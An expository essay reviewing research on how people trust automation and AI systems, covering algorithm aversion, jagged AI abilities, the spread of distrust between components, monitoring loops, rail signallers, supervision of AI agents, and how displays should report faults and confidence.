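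*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared human and automated partners in two simulated process-control experiments. In the second, operators' decisions about sharing work with a human partner depended heavily on how trustworthy they thought they would seem to that partner, but this had no such effect when the partner was automated. The finding concerns how people divide up work, so it doesn't show that a fault reduces trust in a machine more than in a colleague.

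Comparing how much operators rely on colleagues and on automation could give a misleading picture of trust. An operator who leaves a task with a colleague after a mistake may be considering how the colleague would react to losing it. If operators have no such concern about an automatic controller, their reliance could fall faster after the controller's mistake even if trust fell equally in both cases. This concern would have been weak in the study where participants chose between a statistical model and an anonymous stranger, so it can't explain every preference for humans.

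In the experiments on blatant mistakes, people avoided a person and an algorithm to a similar degree after each had made the same mistake. Unforgiving treatment may therefore be less specific to machines than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests, at least when the mistake is obvious.

### AI systems that find different things difficult

It is fairly safe to assume that a person who fails an easy question would fail a harder one of the same kind, but much less safe to assume this of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that they vary widely between tasks and contexts. The economist Joshua Gans points out in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a small change in the wording of a request can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. A system that is very good on average can still be difficult to use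 if people can't tell where it is reliable.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people deal with this by projecting human difficulty onto AI. In their model, people assume that an agent has a single level of ability and is less likely to succeed on harder tasks. An easy failure is then strong evidence of low ability, and a hard success strong evidence of high ability, as in the table above. The error comes in the measure of difficulty. The difficulty people perceive for the AI is

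λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 people judge difficulty for the AI correctly, and at λ = 1 they simply use their own sense of what is hard.

To test this, the two economists assembled 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests and measured each question's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not predict its mistakes. Participants nonetheless put its chance of answering correctly at about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

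Participants then predicted whether ChatGPT had answered a certain hard question correctly, saw whether it had been right on a different question, and made the prediction again. Since they learned the result each time, a difference between easy and hard mistakes couldn't come from failing to notice the hard ones. From Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates one can work out how much the difficulty of the revealed question mattered:

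| | After a failure: how much further an easy one lowered the prediction | After a success: how much further a hard one raised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human test-taker** | about 11 points | about 16 points |
| **ChatGPT** | about 5 points | about 13 points |

People penalized the AI only about 5 percentage points more for mistakes on easy questions than for mistakes on hard ones, a smaller difference than when they judged other people. The extra credit they gave it for getting hard questions right, compared with easy ones, was considerably larger. The revealed questions differed somewhat more in difficulty for successes than for mistakes, which explains a little of this. The rest fits the older finding that success can be stronger evidence about ability than failure.

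Projection had larger effects with an AI chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real mistakes that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable mistakes, and about as many saw the less reasonable ones. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the less reasonable mistakes. Offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes.

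Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, because the chatbot was highly accurate overall. It isn't clear that they are right about what the parents should have concluded. Both kinds of mistake came from the same chatbot, but the parents didn't know how good it was. If bad chatbots confuse car seats with baby food much more often than good ones do, the stranger mistake is stronger evidence of a bad chatbot, for the same reason as the odd reading in the controller example. Settling this would require comparing the mistakes of many chatbots of different quality.

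Projection can also cause too much trust. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI. Humans answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly, so the sensible choice was to use the AI only for the hard questions. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every question, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a black box. Participants who had watched it solve hard problems apparently assumed that it must be good at easy ones too.

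*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people similarly expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such inferences over a much wider range of subjects. They collected 18,972 examples in which someone estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise the estimate. People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic.

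The researchers then trained a program on these data to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one of their examples, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. These figures measure how often people revise an estimate, not how large the revisions are.

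Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When a wrong answer was so harmful that a user would need to be 99% sure, it did worst of the eight, although the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. People saw a capable model get something right and became too confident about the next question. These models are now old, and people's expectations have presumably changed along with the systems.

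The newest experiment gives less support to the idea that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

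More errors lowered the bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). Errors on easy diagrams did reduce people's expectations of AI in a questionnaire, and in a follow-up analysis they lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

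People in this experiment reacted surprisingly little to mistakes of any kind. Those who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid 27 cents for a chance at 50, which makes sense if the chance of success is about 54%. Those who had seen it succeed five times out of ten bid 21 cents, which makes sense if the chance is 42%. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, although the success rates they had seen differed by 40. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in the bidding phase, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

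The lack of a difference between easy and hard errors may also be less surprising than Anthis and colleagues found it. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included both, so the average bid could stay about the same even if people paid attention to which diagrams the tool had failed on. Comparing the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether people paid attention to this.

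Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on whether the pattern of errors matches what the user expected and how clearly the user can see that pattern. They give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. People rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly where its abilities end. In their experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty range, which made the pattern fairly easy to learn. They expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more, and propose to test that next.

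### When an easy mistake is poor evidence about hard tasks

A mistake is poor evidence of low ability if good systems make it as often as bad ones. A mistake on one task is also poor evidence about another if the two tasks depend on different processes inside the system. ChatGPT became known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, so counting letters is harder for them than for a child who can spell. The mistake was a good reason not to use the system for crosswords, but much weaker evidence about whether it could summarise a contract.

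*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how AI performance carries over from one task to another are badly wrong, because the systems lack many of the mental processes behind human performance. If so, a user learns more by testing the system on the work it will do than by asking it a few easy questions and extrapolating.

A mistake on an easy task is much better evidence about a hard task when the hard task includes the easy one. Suppose that an AI system gets 1% of simple additions wrong and a financial plan needs 50 of them. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the chance of at least one error in the plan is about 39%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simple errors can still derail AI systems during projects with many steps. A single wrong sum may do no harm in a conversation, but it gives a user good reason to check the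 plan. If the checks caught nine out of ten errors, the chance that at least one remained would fall to about 5%.

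## How distrust spreads and changes the operator's behaviour

An operator who loses trust in the pump's display may come to doubt the rest of the pump, or even the heater and the valve. Lower trust may also change what the operator does. Some people switch off a controller they doubt, some watch it more closely, and many carry on as before.

### From the display to the control

Muir and Moray concluded in *Trust in automation. Part II* that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component. The second Tsukuba replication gave a similar result. Jieun Lee reports that average trust in the pump's control was 80.8 with an accurate display, 78.8 with a constant display error and 69.0 with a variable one, although the pump carried out commands equally well in all three cases. The effect has a Bayes factor of about 31 and is one of the better supported results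 of that experiment.

The evidence that distrust spreads from the control to the display is weaker. Trust in the display averaged 64.5 when the control had a constant error and 71.1 when it was exact. This effect had a p-value of 0.01, but the Bayes factor of 0.34 favours no effect by about three to one. Neither kind of spread was significant in the first replication, although Lee's results, averaged across the individual pumps, show trust in the control falling from 84.2 with an accurate display to 77.1 when the display had a variable error.

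Distrust may not have spread from the display to the control among the operators at Tsukuba. For it to spread, they would have had to know that the display was at fault and then doubt the control as well. They could seldom tell display errors from control errors, so they may have doubted both functions from the start. A better test would be to tell operators that only the display is faulty and see whether their trust in the control still falls.

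### From one component to its neighbours

Muir and Moray found that distrust did not spread to an independent component, the three-way valve. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because it rests on a non-significant result in a very small group. But John Lee and Moray found much the same in their own plant, where trust in a faulty part could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

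Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009) gave people two automated aids, one perfectly reliable and one not, and people tended to treat the pair as a single unit, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) extended the test to four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Telling participants about the aids and giving them feedback improved their overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust. In another experiment, on airline passengers, a fault in the oxygen masks lowered trust in all the aircraft's automated devices, usually by nearly as much as in the masks.

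Whether an operator is wrong to distrust one part because another has failed depends on what the parts have in common. Suppose that a pump and a heater each have a 2% chance of a defect of their own, and that there is a 1% chance of a bad power supply that disrupts both. The chance of a heater problem is then about 3%. If the pump misbehaves, that chance rises to about 35%, because the power supply is now a likely cause. If the two had separate, sound power supplies, it would stay at 2%. An operator who doesn't know how the plant is wired therefore has some reason to doubt the heater after the pump misbehaves, but an operator who has been told that the second aid is always right has no such reason to doubt it when the first one errs.

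Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review several attempts to stop distrust in one part of a system from spreading to the others. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave some participants four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, but distrust spread among them just as it did among four similar ones. Separate feedback on each part helped somewhat in a study by Walliser and colleagues (2016). Participants who received it no longer trusted all the parts equally, but the unreliable part still lowered their trust in the rest.

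Experience with the plant may matter more. Only three of the studies that Lopez and colleagues discuss ran over several days and sessions, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. Muir and Moray's operators had also trained for at least seven sessions. Over several days, operators have time to see that the heater keeps working when the pump doesn't, which may convince them more than an experimenter's assurance. Workload may also matter, because keeping a separate opinion of each aid takes effort, and many of the studies that found system-wide trust imposed time pressure, a difficult main task or a second task.

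Lopez and colleagues instead tried giving each part of the system its own voice. In their study, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Some had one assistant for the whole house, and others had one for each room. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time.

| Average trust, out of 100 | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
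|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Living room** | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| **Other three rooms** | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

The researchers interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because trust changed in every room. But trust rose by 19 points in the three rooms without failures, so distrust did not spread. They acknowledge that participants may have been correcting their low initial ratings of lights that had never failed, though it's odd that the four-voice group didn't do the same. The assistant's own reports may instead explain the rise. It announced each failure plainly, which may have made its reports of success in other rooms easier to believe. In the four-voice group, the three reliable assistants had no failures to announce, so they could not have gained trust this way.

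The number of voices made no significant difference to behaviour. Both groups used the living-room automation less once it became unreliable.

Designers don't always want component-specific trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every part works, so the operator should stop using all the parts when one fails. But the operator can shut down a working heater without trusting it any less, so the designer needs a rule about when to use the parts.

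### From one AI system to all of them

Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied how distrust spreads between systems that, unlike the parts of a plant, may share little beyond being called AI. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes their 13 experiments, in which more than 3,000 people responded to written scenarios where an AI or a human made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme. An AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs with similar duties more than a human's failure affected opinions of other humans. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference.

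*The AI Double Standard* extended the idea to moral judgement. According to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who watched one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to all AI systems, more than they did with human agents. The 2026 paper also describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. This effect seems to work through people's beliefs about how well humans and AI perform together.

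A shared label could have this effect because people know too little about AI systems to tell them apart. Most people have met thousands of other people and know that one clerk's carelessness is weak evidence about the next clerk, but they may have used only two or three AI systems. Judging one system by another's faults isn't always a mistake, since products with different names may run on the same underlying model and share its faults. Participants in studies that use written scenarios can't find out whether two systems share a model. They also do no work that depends on the system, so these studies are better evidence of people's opinions than of what they would do with a second system.

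### Trust and use

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and use of it. The correlation was much weaker in the replications, at 0.31 in the first and a non-significant 0.09 in the second. Squaring these figures shows that trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use in the first replication and 1% in the second.

The way people used the automatic mode explains part of this. With the faultless pump in the second replication, participants spent an average of 30.0% of the time in automatic mode, with a standard deviation of 48.3 points. These figures are possible only if three of the ten participants used automatic mode the whole time and the other seven never used it. Average use hardly varied between pumps, from 23% to 31%, although average trust ranged from 71 to 87. Most people evidently chose a way of working and kept to it even when faults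 lowered their trust.

The wording of the question may also have weakened the correlation. Operators rated their trust in the pump, which delivers the milk in both modes, so someone who distrusts it can't avoid it by typing in the flow rate by hand. In the second replication, the experimenters corrected any participant who took "the pump system" to mean the automatic controller, which may be one reason the correlation was lower there. Participants in that experiment said they trusted the pump in 75 of 90 runs but preferred the automatic mode in fewer than 30.

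Participants used the automatic mode about 12% of the time in the original study, 64% in the first replication and 27% in the second. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, and that participants in the first replication found manual control hard and expected the automatic mode to score better. Growing familiarity with automation can't explain the gap between the two replications, which drew on students at the same university only a couple of years apart. Lee had expected engineering students to use the automatic mode less because of their affinity for technology, and they did, but seven of the twelve participants in the first replication were also engineering students.

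The difference between the replications could plausibly be due to chance rather than any of these causes. Lee's test gives a Bayes factor in the trillions, but its degrees of freedom suggest that it compared nine pump averages from each study as though they came from different people. Most people used one mode nearly all the time, so counting people is more realistic. Roughly six of nine people favoured the automatic mode in the first replication and three of ten in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five.

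### Self-confidence as the other half of the choice

John Lee and Moray (1994) proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand. They tend to use the automation when trust is higher and take over when self-confidence is higher. Two invented operators show what follows, with both ratings out of 100:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
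| **Self-confidence** | 90 | 35 |
| **Trust before a fault** | 80 | 55 |
| **Choice before the fault** | manual | automatic |
| **Trust after losing 15 points** | 65 | 40 |
| **Choice after the fault** | manual | automatic |

Operator A trusts the automation more than B does but doesn't use it. A researcher who compared only their trust and use would find a negative relationship, even though both operators follow the rule exactly. The fault lowers each operator's trust by 15 points but changes neither one's behaviour. If a second fault lowered trust by another 10 points, B's trust would fall to 30, below B's self-confidence, and B would switch to manual control, which A was already using.

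In John Lee's dissertation, a statistical model that combined the two ratings over time with each person's leaning toward manual or automatic control accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. That is far more than trust explained at Tsukuba, but the figures are for the whole model, and personal leanings may account for much of the explained variation. In a further experiment, these leanings corresponded to operators' general attitudes toward automation.

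The second replication gives the rule only slight support. When trust exceeded self-confidence, operators spent 31% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 25% when self-confidence was higher. They also made 19 manual adjustments, compared with 45. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.59, which left fairly small gaps between them. Some of the women also reported high self-confidence while running the pump automatically throughout. They may have taken the question to be about running the plant well by any means.

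Jieun Lee describes a few participants whose behaviour illustrates the rule more clearly. They had used the automatic mode in training and tried manual control when the test sessions began. After several failures, which Lee attributes to their lack of skill, they rated their trust in the pump very low and went back to the automatic mode. They relied on it more even though their trust had fallen, presumably because their self-confidence had fallen further.

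### Trust and monitoring

Operators in John Lee's fourth experiment looked more often at automation they distrusted, in line with Muir and Moray's result. Stephanie Drzakowski argues from a simulation of airport security that deciding whether to monitor automation is separate from deciding whether to use it. In the simulation, 253 students had to choose whether to have an automatic screener look for guns and knives in X-ray images, and then whether to check the screener for errors. Trust significantly affected both choices.

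Checking trusted automation less often is reasonable up to a point. Suppose that each check costs an operator c litres of milk through distraction from other work, that faults occur λ times an hour, and that an unnoticed fault wastes L litres an hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is then

c/T + λLT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/(λL)). An operator who believes that faults are a quarter as frequent should therefore check half as often. With c at 1 litre, L at 50 litres an hour and one fault every 100 hours, the cost of being wrong about the fault rate looks like this:

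| How often the operator believes faults occur | Time between checks | Actual cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 hours (correct) | 2 hours | 1.0 litres |
| Every 400 hours | 4 hours | 1.25 litres |
| Every 10,000 hours | 20 hours | 5.05 litres |

In this example, overtrust does little harm when it is moderate but serious harm when it is extreme. How long extreme overtrust lasts depends on whether the operator finds out about the faults.

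### Two loops

Both use and monitoring affect what the operator learns next, so a mistaken level of trust can sustain itself.

Lee and See point out that people who stop using automation they distrust miss any improvement in it. The same lack of evidence can keep them from using a machine that was good from the start. For example, an operator who follows the Beta model might start at α = 3 and β = 1, a trust of 0.75, and switch to manual control for good once trust falls below 0.70. If the machine succeeds nine times out of ten, there is a 10% chance that it fails on first use, which lowers trust to 3/5, or 0.60. There is another 9% chance that it succeeds once and then fails, which leaves trust at 4/6, or 0.67. So 19% of such operators would abandon a very good machine within two uses. Operators who start out trusting a machine too much would keep using it and learn how reliable it is, so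 undeserved distrust should last longer than undeserved trust. Displays that let operators observe automation they aren't using could weaken this effect.

The other loop works through monitoring. An operator who trusts the automation checks it less often, and so sees fewer of its faults and has less reason to lower that trust. The operator will eventually notice a persistent fault, either at the next check or when the vat runs dry, but can easily miss one that comes and goes. If a wrong reading lasts ten minutes, an operator who checks every two hours has a 1 in 12 chance of seeing it, and one who checks every 20 hours has a 1 in 120 chance. Small harmless faults are especially easy to miss because they don't spoil any milk, which would alert the operator.

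A wary operator who keeps the automation running and watches it constantly will see nearly all of its small faults. Two people with the same pump could then come to trust it to different degrees, because one keeps seeing faults that the other misses. But the wary operator also sees many correct readings, so the gap in trust should close unless the operator gives small faults more weight than they deserve.

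### Rail signallers at work

Both loops are hard to demonstrate, particularly outside the laboratory. The best workplace evidence comes from *Understanding Is Key* by Balfe and colleagues, who observed 21 British rail signallers using Automatic Route Setting, a system that sets the paths of trains from the timetable and determines which late trains go first. All had at least five years' experience with it. An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signaller then filled in a questionnaire about trust.

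In 24 observation sessions, only one signaller chose not to use the system. The rest left it on and overrode it where they saw fit, by setting a route before the system could or disabling it on one stretch of track. This was less manual control than the signallers' attitudes would suggest. Their overall trust was neutral on average, and most thought the system less competent than themselves. They all agreed that it performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it copes with disruption. Comparing trust with self-confidence explains a choice between two modes fairly well, but these signallers could keep the help with routine trains and still make the decisions they cared about.

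Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who spent less time intervening with those who spent more on the same workstation. Those who intervened less trusted the system more and understood it better, but the two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in a safety-critical system that everyone knows to be reliable.

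The system kept setting most of the routes, so even a distrustful signaller could see it work, which should weaken the first loop. The loop may still persist for late trains. A signaller who always handles these trains manually never sees what the system would have done, and the system doesn't show which route it is about to set.

Trust made no significant difference to monitoring. Signallers spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring, ranging from 16% to 73%, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Professional habit may keep them watching whatever they think of the system. But those who spent more time on things other than signalling, such as chatting or reading, had more faith in routing decisions they were unsure about, which is weak evidence of the second loop.

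These comparisons involve very few people. The monitoring test compared eight signallers with six, so it could reliably have detected only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations or more. Testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity also means 57 tests, and about three should come out significant by chance. Balfe and colleagues found nine, so some of the differences are probably real, but it's hard to say which. A single session may not show what kind of operator someone is. One signaller, observed twice on the same smoothly running workstation, intervened far more one time than the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

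### Supervising AI agents

The user of an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer is in a position rather like the signaller's. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, notes that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all, since even a well-written email may be one the user didn't want to send.

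Operators can also monitor an agent in more than one way. A programmer can make a coding agent ask permission before every command, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong, so a programmer who stops approving each command may still be monitoring the agent. Someone who approves fifty commands by reflex may be checking less than someone who lets them run and reads the results, yet a count of approvals alone would make the first person look more careful. To detect the second loop, a researcher would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each person caught.

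*Assistant or Actor?* cites research in which users easily misjudged agents whose plans looked sensible but contained subtle errors. It also cites evidence that people revise their expectations of a multi-purpose system only cautiously as they move between tasks, so early experience may have an outsized influence on what they later delegate. For example, a user who gives up on an agent after one bad spreadsheet might never find out that it is good at writing code.

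Some AI agents now supervise one another, and their checking follows a similar pattern. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how much less a model checks its teammates, when checking uses up resources, than the same model does with no memory of them. Agents stopped checking a teammate with a good record and started again after a single failure. Some models then checked only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious toward the whole team, much as some human participants' trust was component-specific and others' was system-wide. Several failures close together had a more lasting effect than the same number spread out. These findings about software can't confirm anything about human operators, but they show a drawback of distrust that the milk-plant studies barely cover. Agents that kept verifying everything used more resources on checks, hesitated longer,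 and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

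## What operators should be told about automated performance

If operators trust automation according to how competent it seems, a designer who wants that trust to match its actual competence has to give them evidence of how well it performs. But better evidence may not make their judgement more accurate, because a screen that shows more of what the pump does also shows more of its harmless faults, and Muir and Moray found that those lower trust too.

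How much trust the pump deserves depends on what the operator wants from it. If it wastes milk once in 100 runs and shows a wrong but harmless figure in five others, it deserves a trust of 0.99 for producing milk and 0.94 for doing everything correctly. In the Beta model, an operator who counts all six runs as failures ends up with a trust of 0.94, or about 0.89 if failures weigh twice as much as successes. Both values are too low for someone deciding whether to leave the pump running overnight, who should care mostly about the milk. Hiding the five harmless faults would bring the operator's estimate back to 0.99, but the display would need a way to hide only those five.

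### Three ways to report one fault

Take a flow display that occasionally reads 10% too high for a minute. The operator has asked for 20 litres a second and the pump is delivering 20, but the screen shows 22. The designer has at least three options:

- Hide the fault, by showing the requested figure whenever the reading strays from it.
- Show a bare warning, such as "flow fault".
- Show the fault with its size, frequency and effect: "Reading 2 litres a second too high for 1 minute. Third time this week. Delivered flow correct, no milk lost."

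With the first option, the display shows 20 whatever the pump delivers. If the pump delivered 22, a full 500-litre vat taking in 20 litres a second would run dry in a little over four minutes, with the display still showing 20. A system that could identify harmless deviations in order to hide only those could just as easily show the operator which deviations are harmless.

An operator given only a warning has to work out what it means. Suppose that 95 of every 100 deviations appear only on the display and the other five are real faults. Stopping the pump loses 40 litres of output, leaving a real fault alone loses 500, and checking the vat level first loses 5 because it distracts the operator from other work.

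| What the operator has | Cheapest response | Loss per 100 deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **No sign of the fault** | none | 2,500 litres |
| **A bare warning and no way to check it** | ignore it | 2,500 litres |
| **A bare warning and a readable vat level** | check every time, stop the pump if the vat is draining | 700 litres |
| **An accurate report of the effect** | stop the pump in the five harmful cases | 200 litres |

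An operator who can't check the bare warning does best to ignore it, because stopping the pump every time would lose 4,000 litres. People who ignore alarms may therefore be reasoning quite well. If ten deviations in 100 were real, stopping every time would be the better choice, and even an uninformative warning would save some milk.

The fuller report works best here, but only if it is true. A controller has no basis for reporting "delivered flow correct" if it calculated the flow from the same faulty sensor. It needs a second measurement, such as the vat level.

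A harmless fault can be a symptom of a defect that does harm later, so a report of "no milk lost" should also include the cause, or a note that it is not yet known. The fault's frequency helps here, because three wrong readings in a week after none for a year suggest that something is getting worse.

American airworthiness standards for large aircraft already require something like the third option. Section 25.1322 requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what action, if any, to take. It also ranks alerts by urgency. A warning calls for immediate action, a caution for immediate awareness and later action, and an advisory for awareness and perhaps later action. Under this scheme, a draining vat would justify a warning, and a wrong figure when the flow is right would justify an advisory. Designers must also limit the effects of false and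 nuisance alerts. The ranking is based on what the crew has to do, so it doesn't show how a long list of advisories would affect their trust.

Operators know a plant mostly through its displays, so a display that misreports the pump is a fault in the automation. It can do more damage than having no display. Sarter and colleagues tested status displays, which describe the situation, and command displays, which recommend an action, with pilots flying into icing conditions. Accurate information from either kind helped the pilots. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than at baseline, especially when it came as a command or when the icing was unfamiliar. The researchers suggest using status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In the dairy, an operator who sees a flow of 22 can compare it with the vat level, whereas an instruction to lower the setting to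 18.2 gives them less to check.

### Why a stand-in needs current information

Most operators sometimes have to take over from the automation, so they need more than a weekly summary of the pump's performance, which might be enough for someone who never had to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they need to know about the process beforehand. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They worked out predictions and decisions that would be useful later, which takes longer than reading the dials. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller hasn't done this, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more.

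In the pasteurizer, for instance, a milk temperature of 71 degrees is acceptable. An operator who has watched it fall from 78 over the last ten minutes knows that the milk will soon be too cold and may already know why, but one who has just sat down sees only that the temperature is acceptable.

Good automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly clogs, a controller can keep the flow at 20 litres a second by driving the pump harder. The flow looks perfect until the pump reaches its limit. Then the flow starts to fall, and the operator has to deal with a badly blocked pipe. A report of output alone would have been accurate throughout but misleading about how well things were going. The operator also needs to see how hard the pump is working and how much capacity it has left.

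Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and should monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. The first recommendation contradicts the common idea that a good machine should degrade gracefully. A gradual decline may do less damage at first, but it is harder to notice.

Bainbridge was sceptical that more displays would solve the problem. Operators won't keep watching a screen if the computer behind it hardly ever fails, and a mass of flashing red lights confuses them. Making them write down readings may not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Some designers had proposed making faults more frequent to keep operators alert, but Bainbridge thought this was a mistake because operators would then stop trusting the system. She also wondered whether a very readable display might teach operators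 less about the process, since they could take it in with less thought. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they identify drawbacks that a test of a new display could easily miss.

### Explaining mistakes

Designers might try to limit the damage from visible faults by explaining them. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Participants used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err.

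The explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid didn't deserve them. Raising trust is therefore different from calibrating it, which means bringing it closer to what the automation can do. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment with only one aid. The following trust ratings are invented:

| | Aid that is right 90% of the time | Aid that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
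| **No explanation** | 60 | 60 |
| **Reassuring explanation** | 75 | 75 |
| **Informative explanation** | 85 | 62 |

If the right rating is 90 for the good aid and 60 for the poor one, the reassuring explanation reduces the error for the good aid from 30 points to 15 but creates a 15-point error for the poor one. A researcher who tested only the good aid would conclude that the explanation had improved calibration. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) cites Dzindolet and colleagues' work as showing that explanations lead to more appropriate reliance. That fits people who had wrongly given up on a good aid, but it is too favourable as a general description because the explanations also produced unwarranted trust.

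An explanation of an aid's mistakes can help people calibrate their trust if it tells them when to doubt the aid. Someone who learns that an aid mistakes human-shaped shadows for soldiers can be more careful with shadowy pictures and rely on the aid more for others. An experimenter could test whether this happens by comparing trust in the aid on the two kinds of picture. If the explanation raised trust equally for both, it probably just made the mistakes seem excusable.

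Trust can also grow while a serious gap in people's knowledge remains. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, sponsored a study of early adopters of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle. The drivers' trust in the system increased, but only two understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles. They made few critical errors, and only one failed to respond to the system's alerts when it exceeded its limits in critical events. Growing trust could still be dangerous for a driver who expected the car to brake for a stationary queue.

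### Showing confidence case by case

Knowing that an aid is right 70% of the time doesn't help an operator decide whether to follow it now. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave some pilots a better basis for that decision. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence, including how that confidence had changed over time.

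Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite recoveries, so persisting with the wrong one makes things worse. The result is unusually good evidence for this kind of display because the participants were professionals and the display improved their flying as well as their beliefs about the aid.

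To see where the benefit comes from, suppose the aid is confident in half of all cases, and pilots without it would choose correctly 60% of the time.

| | Aid right when confident | Aid right when unsure | Correct choices if pilots always follow it | Correct choices if pilots follow it only when it is confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate confidence** | 95% | 45% | 70% | 77.5% |
| **Meaningless confidence** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% |

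When an aid displays accurate confidence in its own advice, pilots can rely on it where it is strong and use their own judgement where it is weak, without any improvement in the aid itself. If the displayed confidence is meaningless, this sensible strategy does more harm than ignoring the display, because pilots overrule the aid in cases where it is still better than they are. Designers therefore have to test whether the confidence is accurate before displaying it.

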